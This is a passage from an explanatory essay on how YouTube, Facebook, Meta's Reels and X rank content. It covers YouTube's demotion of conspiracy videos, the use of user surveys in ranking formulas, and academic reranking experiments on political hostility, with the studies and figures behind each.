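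Faddoul and colleagues' classifier may also have exaggerated the rebound. Comments account for about half the weight in its decisions, and a sober programme about UFOs can attract believers who fill the comments with talk of cover-ups. Buntain and colleagues found 28 videos on the classifier's list that came from mainstream news channels. Most were about UFOs, including one called "Neil deGrasse Tyson: UFO doesn't mean aliens". Faddoul and colleagues corrected for the average rate of false alarms, but that rate could have risen as mainstream channels came to supply more of the flagged videos. Some of the rebound is probably real, because they also found channels devoted to conspiracy theories that YouTube kept recommending throughout.

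The demotion was also uneven by subject. Flat-earth claims, miracle cures and 9/11 theories, the three examples in YouTube's announcement, had become rare in the recommendations. The most common conspiracy themes were alternative science and history, religious prophecy, and political theories such as QAnon, which holds that a secret group controls the American government. The FBI had warned in 2019 that such political theories were very likely to motivate some extremists to commit crimes. Faddoul and colleagues found no conspiracy recommendations about the new coronavirus in early 2020, though many such videos were on the site, which suggests that YouTube could act faster when it chose to.

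Buntain and colleagues asked whether the demotion also reduced the spread of these videos elsewhere. They collected 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit posts from the four months on either side of the announcement, extracted the links to YouTube, and compared four groups of videos. For each group they fitted a model of this form:

ln(v(t) + 1) = β₁ ln(V(t) + 1) + β₂ ln(v(t−1) + 1) + β₃ T(t) + β₄ d(t)

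Here v(t) is the number of links to the group's videos on day t, and V(t) is the number of links to any YouTube video. T is 0 before the announcement and 1 after it, and d is the number of days since the announcement. β₃ captures a sudden jump or drop at the announcement, and β₄ captures a gradual change afterwards.

| Group of videos | Change after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 6,752 videos that Faddoul and colleagues' classifier had flagged | Gradual fall of about 0.7% a day on both sites |
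| 40,764 videos from 69 political channels that researchers had labelled an "alternative influence network" | Gradual fall of about 0.3% a day on both sites |
| About 85,800 videos from 80 channels that specialise in conspiracy theories | Up about 16% on Reddit, no significant change on Twitter |
| About 790,000 videos from mainstream news channels, for comparison | Gradual rise on both sites |

A fall of 0.7% a day compounds to nearly 60% over four months. But the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Faddoul and colleagues drew their list from videos YouTube was recommending. Once YouTube recommended fewer conspiracy videos, fewer new ones could enter the list, and people mostly share videos soon after they are posted. Links to videos on the list would have declined even if people were sharing conspiracy videos as much as ever. The third group includes everything the 80 channels posted,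 so it doesn't have this problem, and sharing of those videos did not fall.

The political channels are better evidence that the demotion had effects elsewhere. That group also includes everything the channels posted. An Australian university report that Buntain and colleagues cite found that YouTube's recommendations of such channels dropped from 7.8% to 0.4% of its sample in mid-February 2019. Sharing then declined, though possibly for other reasons. Buntain and colleagues measured links, not views, so they can't tell whether fewer people watched.

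Buntain and colleagues offer two explanations for the increase on Reddit. The channels may have adapted by deleting their most extreme videos and making milder ones, and the researchers found that many of the flagged videos had since been deleted or made private. Or YouTube may have replaced the demoted videos with the most similar ones available, which would often come from the same kind of channel. Either would produce the result in the moon-landing example, where the insinuating video gains the audience of the explicit one.

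### Who still reaches extreme videos

By 2020, YouTube's recommendations rarely led Americans to extreme channels that they didn't already follow. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) used a browser extension, installed by 1,181 people, to record which videos they watched and which ones YouTube recommended to them between July and December 2020. The study used experts' lists to identify "alternative" channels, such as Joe Rogan's or Candace Owens's, and extremist ones, such as that of the white supremacist David Duke.

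Only 15% of participants watched anything from an alternative channel, and 6% watched anything from an extremist one. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. People who subscribed to at least one channel of the same type accounted for 93% of the views of alternative videos and 85% of the views of extremist ones. About half of all these views began on another website.

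Chen and colleagues also defined the popular idea of a "rabbit hole" exactly, using four conditions that a visit to a video had to meet. The table shows how few visits remained as they applied each condition.

| Condition, added to those above it | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
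| The video came from a more extreme type of channel than the one before it | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

One visit in 10,000 is a reassuring rate, but 3% of participants within about five months is equivalent to 30,000 people in every million. Chen and colleagues call their result a lower bound. They add that the people most open to such material may already have been radicalised before 2019, and some of the subscribers they observed could have found their channels through the old recommendations. YouTube's demotion exempts subscribers, so if that happened, the years it took YouTube to act left an audience that the correction doesn't reach.

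Subscription records can't show what people would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts to study this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They used real Americans' viewing histories from October 2021 to December 2022 and chose 125 people, 93 of whom were heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that they would look like identical users to YouTube. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had actually chosen. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, one taking the top suggestion, another a random one from the sidebar and the third a random one from the homepage.

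The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for people who watched centrist channels and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right ones. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

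So the recommendations were milder than what committed partisans chose for themselves. That doesn't show that the recommendations did no harm, and earlier recommendations had helped to form those choices. The study also measured how partisan a channel was, not whether a video was borderline. A channel can give false advice about cancer without being partisan.

Neither team could compare these results with YouTube before 2019. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say that the comparison would require rebuilding the old system, and they limit their conclusions to the later period. Earlier research on what people watched between 2016 and 2019 had found that the audience for extreme channels was small and often arrived from other sites. It is therefore unclear whether the demotion reduced rabbit holes or whether they were already rare.

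More recent work hasn't settled the matter, but it suggests that YouTube's recommendations still depend heavily on what people have already watched. *A Survey of Information Disorder on Video-Sharing Platforms* (2025) concludes from several audits of conspiracy content that viewing history and recommendations together produce filter bubbles, where people mostly see more of the same, while other personal attributes matter little. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2020, when nearly half of the recommendations beside an alternative video led to another one. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking* (2026) examines the role that Google's tracking of people on other websites plays in YouTube's political and misinformation recommendations.

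### Did YouTube correct the objective?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that YouTube had corrected its policy and repaired its reputation without changing its objective. The system still chose videos by predicted clicks, viewing time and satisfaction, and YouTube then subtracted a penalty for a small class of videos that were embarrassing it. On this view, whatever made conspiracy videos do well in 2018 still affects every video that the evaluators haven't been told to look for. The findings on subject matter fit this, since the three named topics nearly disappeared while prophecy and QAnon did not.

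The sceptic is wrong in a narrow sense, because a penalty term is part of what the ranking system maximises. Someone who believes the earth is flat may watch a flat-earth video to the end, rate it highly and come back the next day for more. No proxy based on the viewer's behaviour or opinions would show a fault, and neither would the kind of long experiment that exposed clickbait. A penalty is preferable here because only a judgement from outside the feed can detect such a fault, and YouTube's evaluators provide one.

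But this kind of correction covers only what people have thought to name, and it depends on what the company wants. Faddoul and colleagues conclude from the coronavirus example that the choice of what to demote is "a question of policy more than technology". That choice cost YouTube little. People spent less time watching borderline videos than meditation videos, so removing most of the viewing that came from recommendations would hardly have affected revenue, and advertisers and politicians were pleased. The demotion is therefore some evidence that YouTube will correct a fault that doesn't show up in its engagement numbers, but it doesn't show that the company would do so at a substantial cost.

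### After YouTube loosened its rules

Outside pressure can also loosen moderation. In mid-December 2024, after Republicans had spent years attacking platforms for removing too much, YouTube told its moderators to leave more videos up. It raised the share of rule-breaking content allowed in videos made in the public interest from a quarter to half, so a three-hour podcast could contain up to 90 minutes of it instead of 45. The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, describes an example from the training material, a video that wrongly claimed Covid vaccines alter people's genes. YouTube kept it up because it judged that the public interest outweighed the risk of harm.

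This change concerns which videos YouTube removes. The report doesn't show that YouTube has stopped demoting borderline content, or that it still demotes it as strictly as before. YouTube's spokeswoman said the company still aimed to protect free expression while limiting "egregious harm". In the first quarter of 2025, YouTube removed 22% more videos for hateful and abusive content than a year earlier.

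Even if the demotion is intact, looser removal rules mean that it has to cover more videos, because those that YouTube would once have deleted now stay on the site and the models have to recognise and demote them. If YouTube also treats "public interest" as a reason not to demote a video, it could end up recommending material that it used to ban. Its definition of borderline also refers to the rules, so when the rules change, the set of borderline videos can change too. Zuckerberg's claim suggests that the extra engagement would shift with it.

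YouTube never announced the new limit, and the public learned of it only because reporters obtained the training material. A weaker penalty on borderline videos would be even harder to notice, because people who look for a video can at least see whether moderators left it up.

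## Survey answers added to the ranking formula

YouTube's evaluators can catch faults that viewing data doesn't show, but only in the categories the company asks them to look for. Platforms also survey users, who can judge any post or video. An item-level survey asks a sample of users about one post or video, such as whether it was worth their time. The company then predicts how other users would answer and adds the prediction to its ranking formula. Cunningham and colleagues summarise a workshop where five of the seven platforms said they already used such surveys. Facebook had also surveyed people when it designed MSI, but it asked about types of interaction, not particular posts.

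Surveys can capture things that engagement data misses. Someone who clicks "like" on a photo of a celebrity at the Grammys may like the Grammys, the celebrity or her dress. A viewer who watches ten videos and regrets it leaves much the same record as one who enjoys all ten. Surveys seem like a natural fix for a proxy failure, but the company still decides what to ask and how much the answers count.

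### From a few answers to a score for every video

The company first shows a question to randomly chosen users, and it has to decide which items to ask about. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google system that asks only about items a person recently engaged with, so it collects no answers about items they skipped. In a study of video recommendations discussed below, Meta's researchers asked about skipped videos too.

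Few people answer the surveys (roughly 2% in Google's system), and asking about every item would disrupt viewing, so the answers cover only a tiny fraction of the possible user-item pairs.

The people who answer also differ from those who don't. Christakopoulou and colleagues found that the more satisfied people were, the more likely they were to respond. Suppose a company surveys 100,000 viewers, of whom 60,000 are satisfied, and 3% of the satisfied viewers and 1% of the others respond. It will get 1,800 answers from satisfied viewers and 400 from the others, and conclude that 82% of viewers are satisfied when only 60% are.

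The second step is therefore to correct for who answers. Google's team trains one model to estimate each person's probability of responding, and gives each answer a weight of one divided by that probability when training the model that predicts satisfaction:

L = Σ (1 / P(answer | u, i, c)) · ℓ(s, ŝ)

Here s is the answer that user u gave about item i in context c (such as the device and time of day), ŝ is the predicted answer, and ℓ measures the error. Training minimizes the total L. In the example, each good answer would count about 33 times and each bad one 100 times, which brings the estimate back to 60%.

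The correction works only if the company can tell from other data who is likely to respond, because it doesn't have the opinions of people who stayed silent. If the satisfied and dissatisfied viewers in the example look alike in every other respect, the model will give them all a 2.2% chance of responding. Every answer then gets the same weight, and the estimate stays at 82%.

Google's correction seems to have helped. In a live test, it reduced unsatisfying engagement overall, with the biggest drop among the users who had answered the fewest surveys, but it slightly increased unsatisfying engagement among those who had answered the most.

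Next, the company trains a model to predict how each viewer would answer about each item. These predictions can be crude. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, where 1 is perfect. At that correlation, a video whose predicted answer is two standard deviations above average will, on average, get an actual answer only 0.4 standard deviations above it. Several platforms also found that the same model predicted answers better for some subjects than others, so they may need to survey more people about politics than about cats, for example.

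The last step is to add the prediction to the formula. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes how YouTube did this. Its system predicted both engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, and satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and ratings. Cunningham and colleagues describe the satisfaction data as including survey answers. The system combined the predictions by "weighted multiplication", and engineers tuned the weights by hand to do well on both engagement and satisfaction.

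Those weights can change which video ranks higher even when the survey answers stay the same. Suppose YouTube expects a viewer to watch video A for 6 minutes and rate it 2 out of 5, and to watch video B for 4 minutes and rate it 4. If it multiplies the two predictions, B wins by 16 to 12. If it takes the square root of the rating first, which halves the rating's weight, A wins by about 8.5 to 8. Without the real weights, outsiders can't tell how often satisfaction outweighs viewing time.

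### Asking whether a reel matches your interests

In January 2026, Meta described a more recent system for Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. Every day Meta asks viewers in some randomly chosen sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta corrects for who responds, converts the answers to yes or no, and trains a small model to predict them.

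Because the answers are so sparse, the small model relies on the main ranking system's existing predictions of what a viewer will do. It learns which combinations of predicted actions go with a yes, and also uses some information about the user and the video. In effect, Meta is using surveys to learn when engagement reflects interest. This should make its predictions better than treating every like or long view as a sign of interest.

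Meta compared the survey model with its earlier rule for guessing people's interests. Precision is the share of a system's picks that viewers agree are good matches, and recall is the share of all good matches that the system finds. A system can improve one at the expense of the other, for instance by picking only the few videos it is surest about, but the survey model improved both. Precision, recall and accuracy (the share of all videos judged correctly) together imply that viewers said yes to about 39% of the videos. The table uses that share to convert Meta's percentages to counts per 1,000 videos.

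| | Earlier rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos picked as good matches | 369 | 411 |
| Picks that viewers agreed with | 178 | 260 |
| Good matches missed | 215 | 133 |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |

The earlier rule was slightly less accurate than calling every video a bad match, which would have been right about 61% of the time. The counts imply correlations of about 0.14 for the rule and 0.41 for the survey model. The survey model's figure is higher than the 0.2 reported at the workshop, though the two platforms may have measured it differently. The survey model still misses a third of the good matches, and viewers reject more than a third of its picks.

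Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users, giving a modest boost to videos with high predicted interest and demoting those with low predicted interest. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. If 39 of every 100 answers had been high before the change, about 41 would have been high after it. Content that broke Facebook's rules fell by 0.34%.

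The better ratings are unsurprising, since a system that ranks partly by predicted survey answers should get better survey answers. The rise in engagement is more informative because it suggests that Meta could show people videos that interested them more without losing activity. The old formula was recommending generic popular videos that people didn't much want or engage with, and correcting this improved both ratings and engagement. But Meta's account omits how long the test ran and which actions it counted as engagement, and all the figures are the company's own.

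Meta also uses the model earlier in the process, to rebuild its profile of each person's interests and to find candidate videos. It reports that every use it deployed improved retention, but doesn't give the sizes of the gains. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company that judges changes by retention will tend to deploy the ones that raise it. We can't tell from Meta's statement how many survey-based changes failed.

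The question also misses harm, because a video can match someone's interests and still be bad for them. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which are harmless for many people but can hurt someone with an eating disorder. That person might well answer that the video matches her interests "a great deal", and the system would show her more like it. The question doesn't cover whether she regrets watching or feels worse afterwards. An average over all users can also hide harm to a small group, so Cunningham and colleagues point to a YouTube change that measured how much "unhealthy" content the 5% of users most exposed to it were seeing. Someone has to decide what is unhealthy to use that measure, and an interest survey doesn't provide a definition.

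*USM* (2024) presents a method that surveys people in the feed about bad experiences and uses their answers to predict and limit such experiences. The paper's premise is that people give much more positive feedback than negative, so recommendation systems tend to neglect negative feedback.

Meta also uses survey answers to help predict engagement. It asks randomly chosen Facebook users whether they feel close to a particular friend in real life, and uses the answers to estimate closeness across trillions of pairs of friends. Reels then shows a "friend bubble" on some videos that a close friend has liked. The term this adds to the ranking formula is the probability that someone will engage with a video after seeing a bubble, so the answers make Facebook's engagement predictions more accurate without changing its objective.

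### Questions that predict whether people return

A company with several possible survey questions needs a way to choose between them. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Meta researchers, compares three questions on a large, unnamed social media platform. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers collected about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each question in 18 countries. They then tried to predict whether each person would return the next day, using the previous 28 days of activity and other data, with and without the person's answer. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

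| Information used | All users | Users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Activity and other data only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Plus a question on how likely the person was to come back for similar posts | 83.0% | 76.0% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. For people with little history, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment. The lack of a significant effect from the other questions doesn't contradict Meta's claim that its interest model improves retention. A person's opinion of one video may reveal little about whether she will open the app tomorrow, even if choosing all her videos by predicted interest makes her slightly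 more likely to return.

Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict a favourable answer to the question about returning, and added two adjustments to the platform's ranking score. If p is the predicted probability of a favourable answer, then:

boost = α, if p is above 0.76

demotion = −β · (0.38 − p), if p is below 0.38

Videos in between keep their original score. The company sets α and β, and the paper doesn't give their values. If β were 0.5, a video with p = 0.18 would lose 0.1 points and one with p = 0.36 would lose only 0.01. Demoting gradually makes sense because the researchers set the lower threshold to be right only 60% of the time, so viewers would have given favourable answers for as many as 40% of the demoted videos.

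In a 14-day test, visits per user rose by 0.03%, or about three extra visits for every 10,000, with a margin of error almost as large as the effect. Quality improved more, as reports of bad content fell by 1.36% and people chose "not interested" 2.6% less often. The adjustments therefore reduced some of the content people disliked without any measured harm to the platform.

The gain in visits is tiny compared with the gain in prediction, perhaps because the question measures people more than videos. Someone who opens an app every morning will probably say she is likely to return whichever video she has just seen. Her answer helps predict her own behaviour but does little to help the system choose which video to show her. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.63 between the answers on returning and on "worth your time", with a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.75, so at least one of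 these figures must be wrong.

Choosing a survey question because its answers predict whether users will return also loses much of what made surveys attractive. A person may be sure she will come back to something she wishes she could give up, and her honest answer will then count in its favour. The discarded question, whether the video was worth her time, might have revealed the problem. Bakhshi and colleagues argue that optimising for users' intentions can resolve the trade-off between growth and responsibility, but their test supports this only for content that people report or dismiss.

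### "Worth your time" and "good for the world"

Facebook had tested the discarded "worth your time" question on political posts in 2020. For 15 days it added predicted answers to the ranking formula for those posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to a leaked document that Cunningham and colleagues cite. This result is more persuasive than a rise in survey scores, because Facebook measured the improvement with something other than the survey. But the test covered only political content, and their summary doesn't report how it affected use of Facebook or whether the gain lasted.

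That year Facebook also asked users whether a kind of post was "good for the world". Unlike the "worth your time" and interest questions, this one invites people to consider effects on others. Someone who enjoys an insulting video about immigrants might call it worth his time and still admit it is bad for the world. Internal documents describe the question as support for models that would demote posts and reduce negative experiences.

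In November 2020, the New York Times reported that Facebook had used survey answers to train a model to predict which posts people would call bad for the world, and had strongly demoted those posts. Users saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. Facebook then tried a weaker demotion, which left more of those posts in the feed but didn't reduce visits, and it preferred that version.

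The strength of a demotion can determine whether it changes the order of posts. Suppose an inflammatory post has a ranking score of 1, an ordinary post has a score of 0.5, and the model gives the inflammatory post an 80% chance of being bad for the world. If Facebook cuts the inflammatory post's score by the full 80%, it falls to 0.2, below the ordinary post. If Facebook applies only three-tenths of that cut, the score falls to 0.76 and the inflammatory post still ranks first. In both cases, Facebook could truthfully say that it used survey answers to demote harmful posts.

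The experiment is strong evidence for the sceptics. Facebook had found a fault through its own surveys, as the optimists would hope, and had a repair that worked by its own measure. It chose a weaker repair because the stronger one reduced visits. Months earlier, Zuckerberg had similarly refused to extend the reshare repair if it materially reduced MSI. Visits might have recovered in a longer test, as watch time did after YouTube demoted trashy videos, but no such test is public. Facebook also had a fair reason for caution, because people can be wrong about what is good for the world, and a strong demotion based on predicted opinion could bury unpopular posts that are true.

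Surveys can still help if the company leaves them out of the formula and uses them to judge other changes. In 2022, Facebook used clicks on the small X that dismisses a post to predict which posts people would dislike, and added that prediction to its ranking. Compared with a control group, survey scores for whether posts were "worth your time" rose 3.3%, and scores for whether a post led to useful political discussion rose 4.3%. Viral inflammatory content fell 8–10%. The survey answers were an independent check because Facebook had not trained the new model to predict them.

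Survey answers may also work in more languages than Facebook's classifiers did. In 2019 Facebook asked people in 20 countries whether a comment was high or low quality. Models that used the answers reportedly "performed well" in languages other than English. Facebook's classifier for civic posts, however, missed much of the material in many countries at risk of violence.

### What the answers can't settle

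People's answers depend heavily on the wording. Workshop participants often found that people answered quite differently when asked whether a post angered them than when asked whether it would anger others. Pollsters have long used the indirect question because people may not admit to their own reactions. But the two questions measure different things, and a company has to decide which one to act on.

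People also tend to give high scores. Several participants said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" was too low a bar to separate good posts from very good ones by much. In one survey, YouTube addressed this by making most of the options strongly positive, on a scale from "not good" through "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding". This spreads out the answers at the top but leaves only one option for everything from a dull video to a harmful one.

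Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can also try different questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey let Facebook say that users had asked for a demotion it already wanted to make. A more generous interpretation is that agreement between users and the company's own measures is some evidence that those measures are right, and that demoting posts users object to is probably more legitimate than relying on the company's opinion alone. A company could support that interpretation by publishing the questions it tried and rejected.

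Broad questions about people's lives avoid some of these problems, but ranking changes hardly affect the answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that effects on outcomes such as well-being and political polarisation are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. If a change improved well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, about 52% of the people who received it would be better off than the average person who didn't.

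Detecting an effect of that size reliably takes about 6,300 answers in each group. Detecting an effect of 0.01 takes about 157,000, and at Google's 2% response rate a company would have to ask nearly eight million people in each group to get them. Facebook could run surveys that large occasionally, but not for each of the hundreds of changes it tests. A ranking system could therefore make people slightly worse off, or slightly better off, many times over without any single experiment detecting it.

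Narrow questions work better than questions about general well-being. One platform found that it could reduce teenagers' experiences of unwanted contact from strangers but could hardly change their well-being overall. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, people reported comparing themselves negatively with others 2% less, but their general well-being didn't change. Meta also asks Facebook and Instagram users whether they have seen bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days. These surveys can catch problems that classifiers miss, such as harassment that only the target would recognise. Narrow questions make specific faults easier to correct, but the company has to suspect a fault before it can ask about it.

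### Gaming a survey

Surveys are harder to game than clicks because users can't choose to receive one. A thousand supporters of a cause can give a video a thousand likes, but if the platform shows a questionnaire on one view in 200 (an invented rate), only about five of them will see one when they each watch it once. Adding 100 favourable answers would take about 20,000 views, even if supporters filled in every questionnaire they saw.

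The buttons that let users report, block or dismiss posts offer much less protection, because anyone can press them at any time. A 2019 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that some Twitter users reported posts to benefit themselves or a cause. Platforms limit this by capping how much such signals count, or by scoring how much they trust each user. Surveys of a random sample need these defences less, although a large group of fake accounts could still distort a survey that gets very few answers about each video.

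Creators can also influence the predictions without changing the survey answers. The Reels model estimates interest partly from predicted likes and shares. If shares and interest usually went together in its training data, a creator who gets people to share a dull video may also raise its predicted interest. The same tactic worked on MSI, but it should work for a shorter time here. Randomly chosen viewers will keep answering that the video doesn't interest them, and when Meta retrains the model on those answers, shares will count for less.

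## Experiments by outside researchers on real feeds

Facebook and YouTube designed nearly all the tests described so far and decided which results to publish. Academic researchers have since run experiments on real users' feeds, some with a company's help and some without. Their results help show whether better corrections were available than the ones the platforms chose, and what the platforms would have given up by using them. Modest improvements seem to have been possible without giving up much, at least in how people feel about their political opponents. Some alternatives also had side effects that a platform watching its usual measures would have missed.

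### Ranking tweets by what people want to see

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether ranking by survey answers could improve the feed on Twitter, now X. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets Twitter's formula had picked for them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

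Compared with tweets in the chronological list, the formula's picks expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more political hostility (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about the other political side (0.17). People still wanted the formula's picks slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological list by 0.18. Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for what these users wanted except on politics, the same subject on which Facebook had begun to give comments and shares less weight in 2021.

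Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the same tweets, about twenty per person. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and the ten highest-scoring tweets formed the list. Ties were common, and the researchers broke them at random. This list was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

But the list achieved this mainly by dropping tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before, and the list did not significantly change how readers felt about either side compared with Twitter's. When asked what they want to see, people apparently prefer fewer attacks on their own side. A platform that ranked political posts this way could improve its survey scores while showing people a more one-sided feed.

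The researchers removed most of the drawback with a small change, breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets. The list then contained much less hostility towards opponents and no extra material from the reader's own side. If a reader says yes to 14 of the 20 tweets, the ten least hostile of those satisfy her stated wishes as well as any other ten of the 14.

Nobody used these lists as a live feed, so their effect on engagement is unknown. The researchers had only twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter's formula had already selected. Civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce in that pool, and a platform would have far more tweets to choose from.

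### Changing a live feed without the platform

Later experiments altered what people saw as they scrolled. When someone opens X in a desktop browser, X's server sends a batch of posts. An extension can intercept the batch and send its text to the researchers' server, where a language model or other classifier scores each post. The server then returns the posts in a new order, sometimes with a few added or removed, and the page looks normal. The control group's posts can also go through the researchers' server and return unchanged, so that any delay affects everyone equally.

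Researchers can use this method without the platform's permission. The information scientist Martin Saveski told Scientific American that until now "only the platforms have had the power to shape and understand these algorithms". But the method works only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. It also relies on volunteers who will install monitoring software, and it mostly rearranges posts that the platform's formula has already chosen.

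The best-known experiment of this kind took place on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues published it in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Affective polarisation is dislike of the other party's supporters, not disagreement with its policies. An earlier draft, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the design in detail.

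A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, distrust and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. About a tenth of the average participant's feed was flagged. The researchers left feeds unchanged for three days. Over the next seven days, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for one group, which saw 91% fewer of them, and added flagged posts for another group, which saw 23% more. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study.

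Afterwards, everyone rated the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who had seen fewer hostile posts rated it 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1. But the experiments were separate, and ratings moved in opposite directions when people saw fewer or more hostile posts, which is hard to attribute to chance. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, though this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

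Stanford University (2025) equates two points with about three years of change in American attitudes. The comparison is fair, but it makes two points sound large because attitudes typically move by less than one point a year.

How much engagement X would lose is less clear. In the 2024 draft, daily visits, time on the site and rates of liking and resharing did not change significantly. In the published version, according to ScienceBlog and The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, though ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. The draft also found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than milder political ones, while political posts in general drew more than posts on other subjects. If that holds more widely, X could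 replace hostile posts with calmer political ones and lose little engagement.

### Five alternative formulas for six months

Ten days is too short to show whether users adjust. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test, run on Facebook, X and Reddit at once from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers tested five ranking methods: three chosen from a competition with the help of expert judges, and two of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of these methods or to a control group that kept the platforms' usual order.

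| Ranker | What it did | Effect on polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same but also lowered insults, moral outrage and similar material | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
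| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted articles from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests | −0.044 |
| All five combined | | −0.027 |

The second ranker gives each item a score of

score = (average of its "bridging" ratings) − (average of its "toxic" ratings)

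Subtracting toxicity can change which post ranks first. Suppose one post tells a moving personal story and then insults the other party, scoring 0.7 for bridging and 0.5 for toxicity, while a calm explanation scores 0.5 and 0.1. The first ranker puts the insulting post on top, but the second subtracts toxicity and puts the explanation on top, by 0.4 to 0.2. This may be why only the second ranker reduced polarisation significantly, although the experiment was too small to show that the two rankers' effects differed.

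The combined effect is tiny, at 0.027 standard deviations, which means about 51% of people with altered feeds would be less polarised than the average person in the control group. On the 100-point scale, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Part of that came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, so their warmth towards opponents rose by less than 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare their figure with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but that earlier figure counts only warmth towards opponents. On that measure, the two results differ by more than the apparent 0.6 degrees.

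The researchers had planned to test ten main outcomes, and only three changed significantly. Even if nothing had changed, testing ten outcomes at the usual 5% level would produce an average of one false positive in every two studies. All five estimates of the effect on polarisation were in the same direction, and the experiment on X had found a similar effect. Without that support, the polarisation result would be fragile.

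Daily use also changed, falling by 0.37 minutes (22 seconds) on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rising by 0.32 minutes on X. The Facebook loss is less than a fifth of the two minutes a day that the company had given up in late 2017. The comparison is rough, because the extension recorded only desktop use and the loss on phones could be larger.

The gain on X is more surprising, and the organisers wrote in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's blog, that they don't know why it happened. Diverse Approval broke the pattern by reducing time on X and leaving time on the other two sites about the same. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's current formula may not be the best available for its business, so a social benefit won't necessarily cost it money. However, time spent is only a proxy for what a business wants,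 and early changes in activity can reverse, as they did in the clickbait experiments.

Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of this, with declines of 0.068 and 0.064, possibly because news can be depressing and both rankers added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow. Add News did best on polarisation but worst on experience, and it didn't improve people's knowledge of the news. The ranker that raised bridging posts and lowered toxic ones looks like the better compromise, since it increased people's trust in others and had no significant effect on reported experience. None of the five rankers had a detectable effect on well-being.

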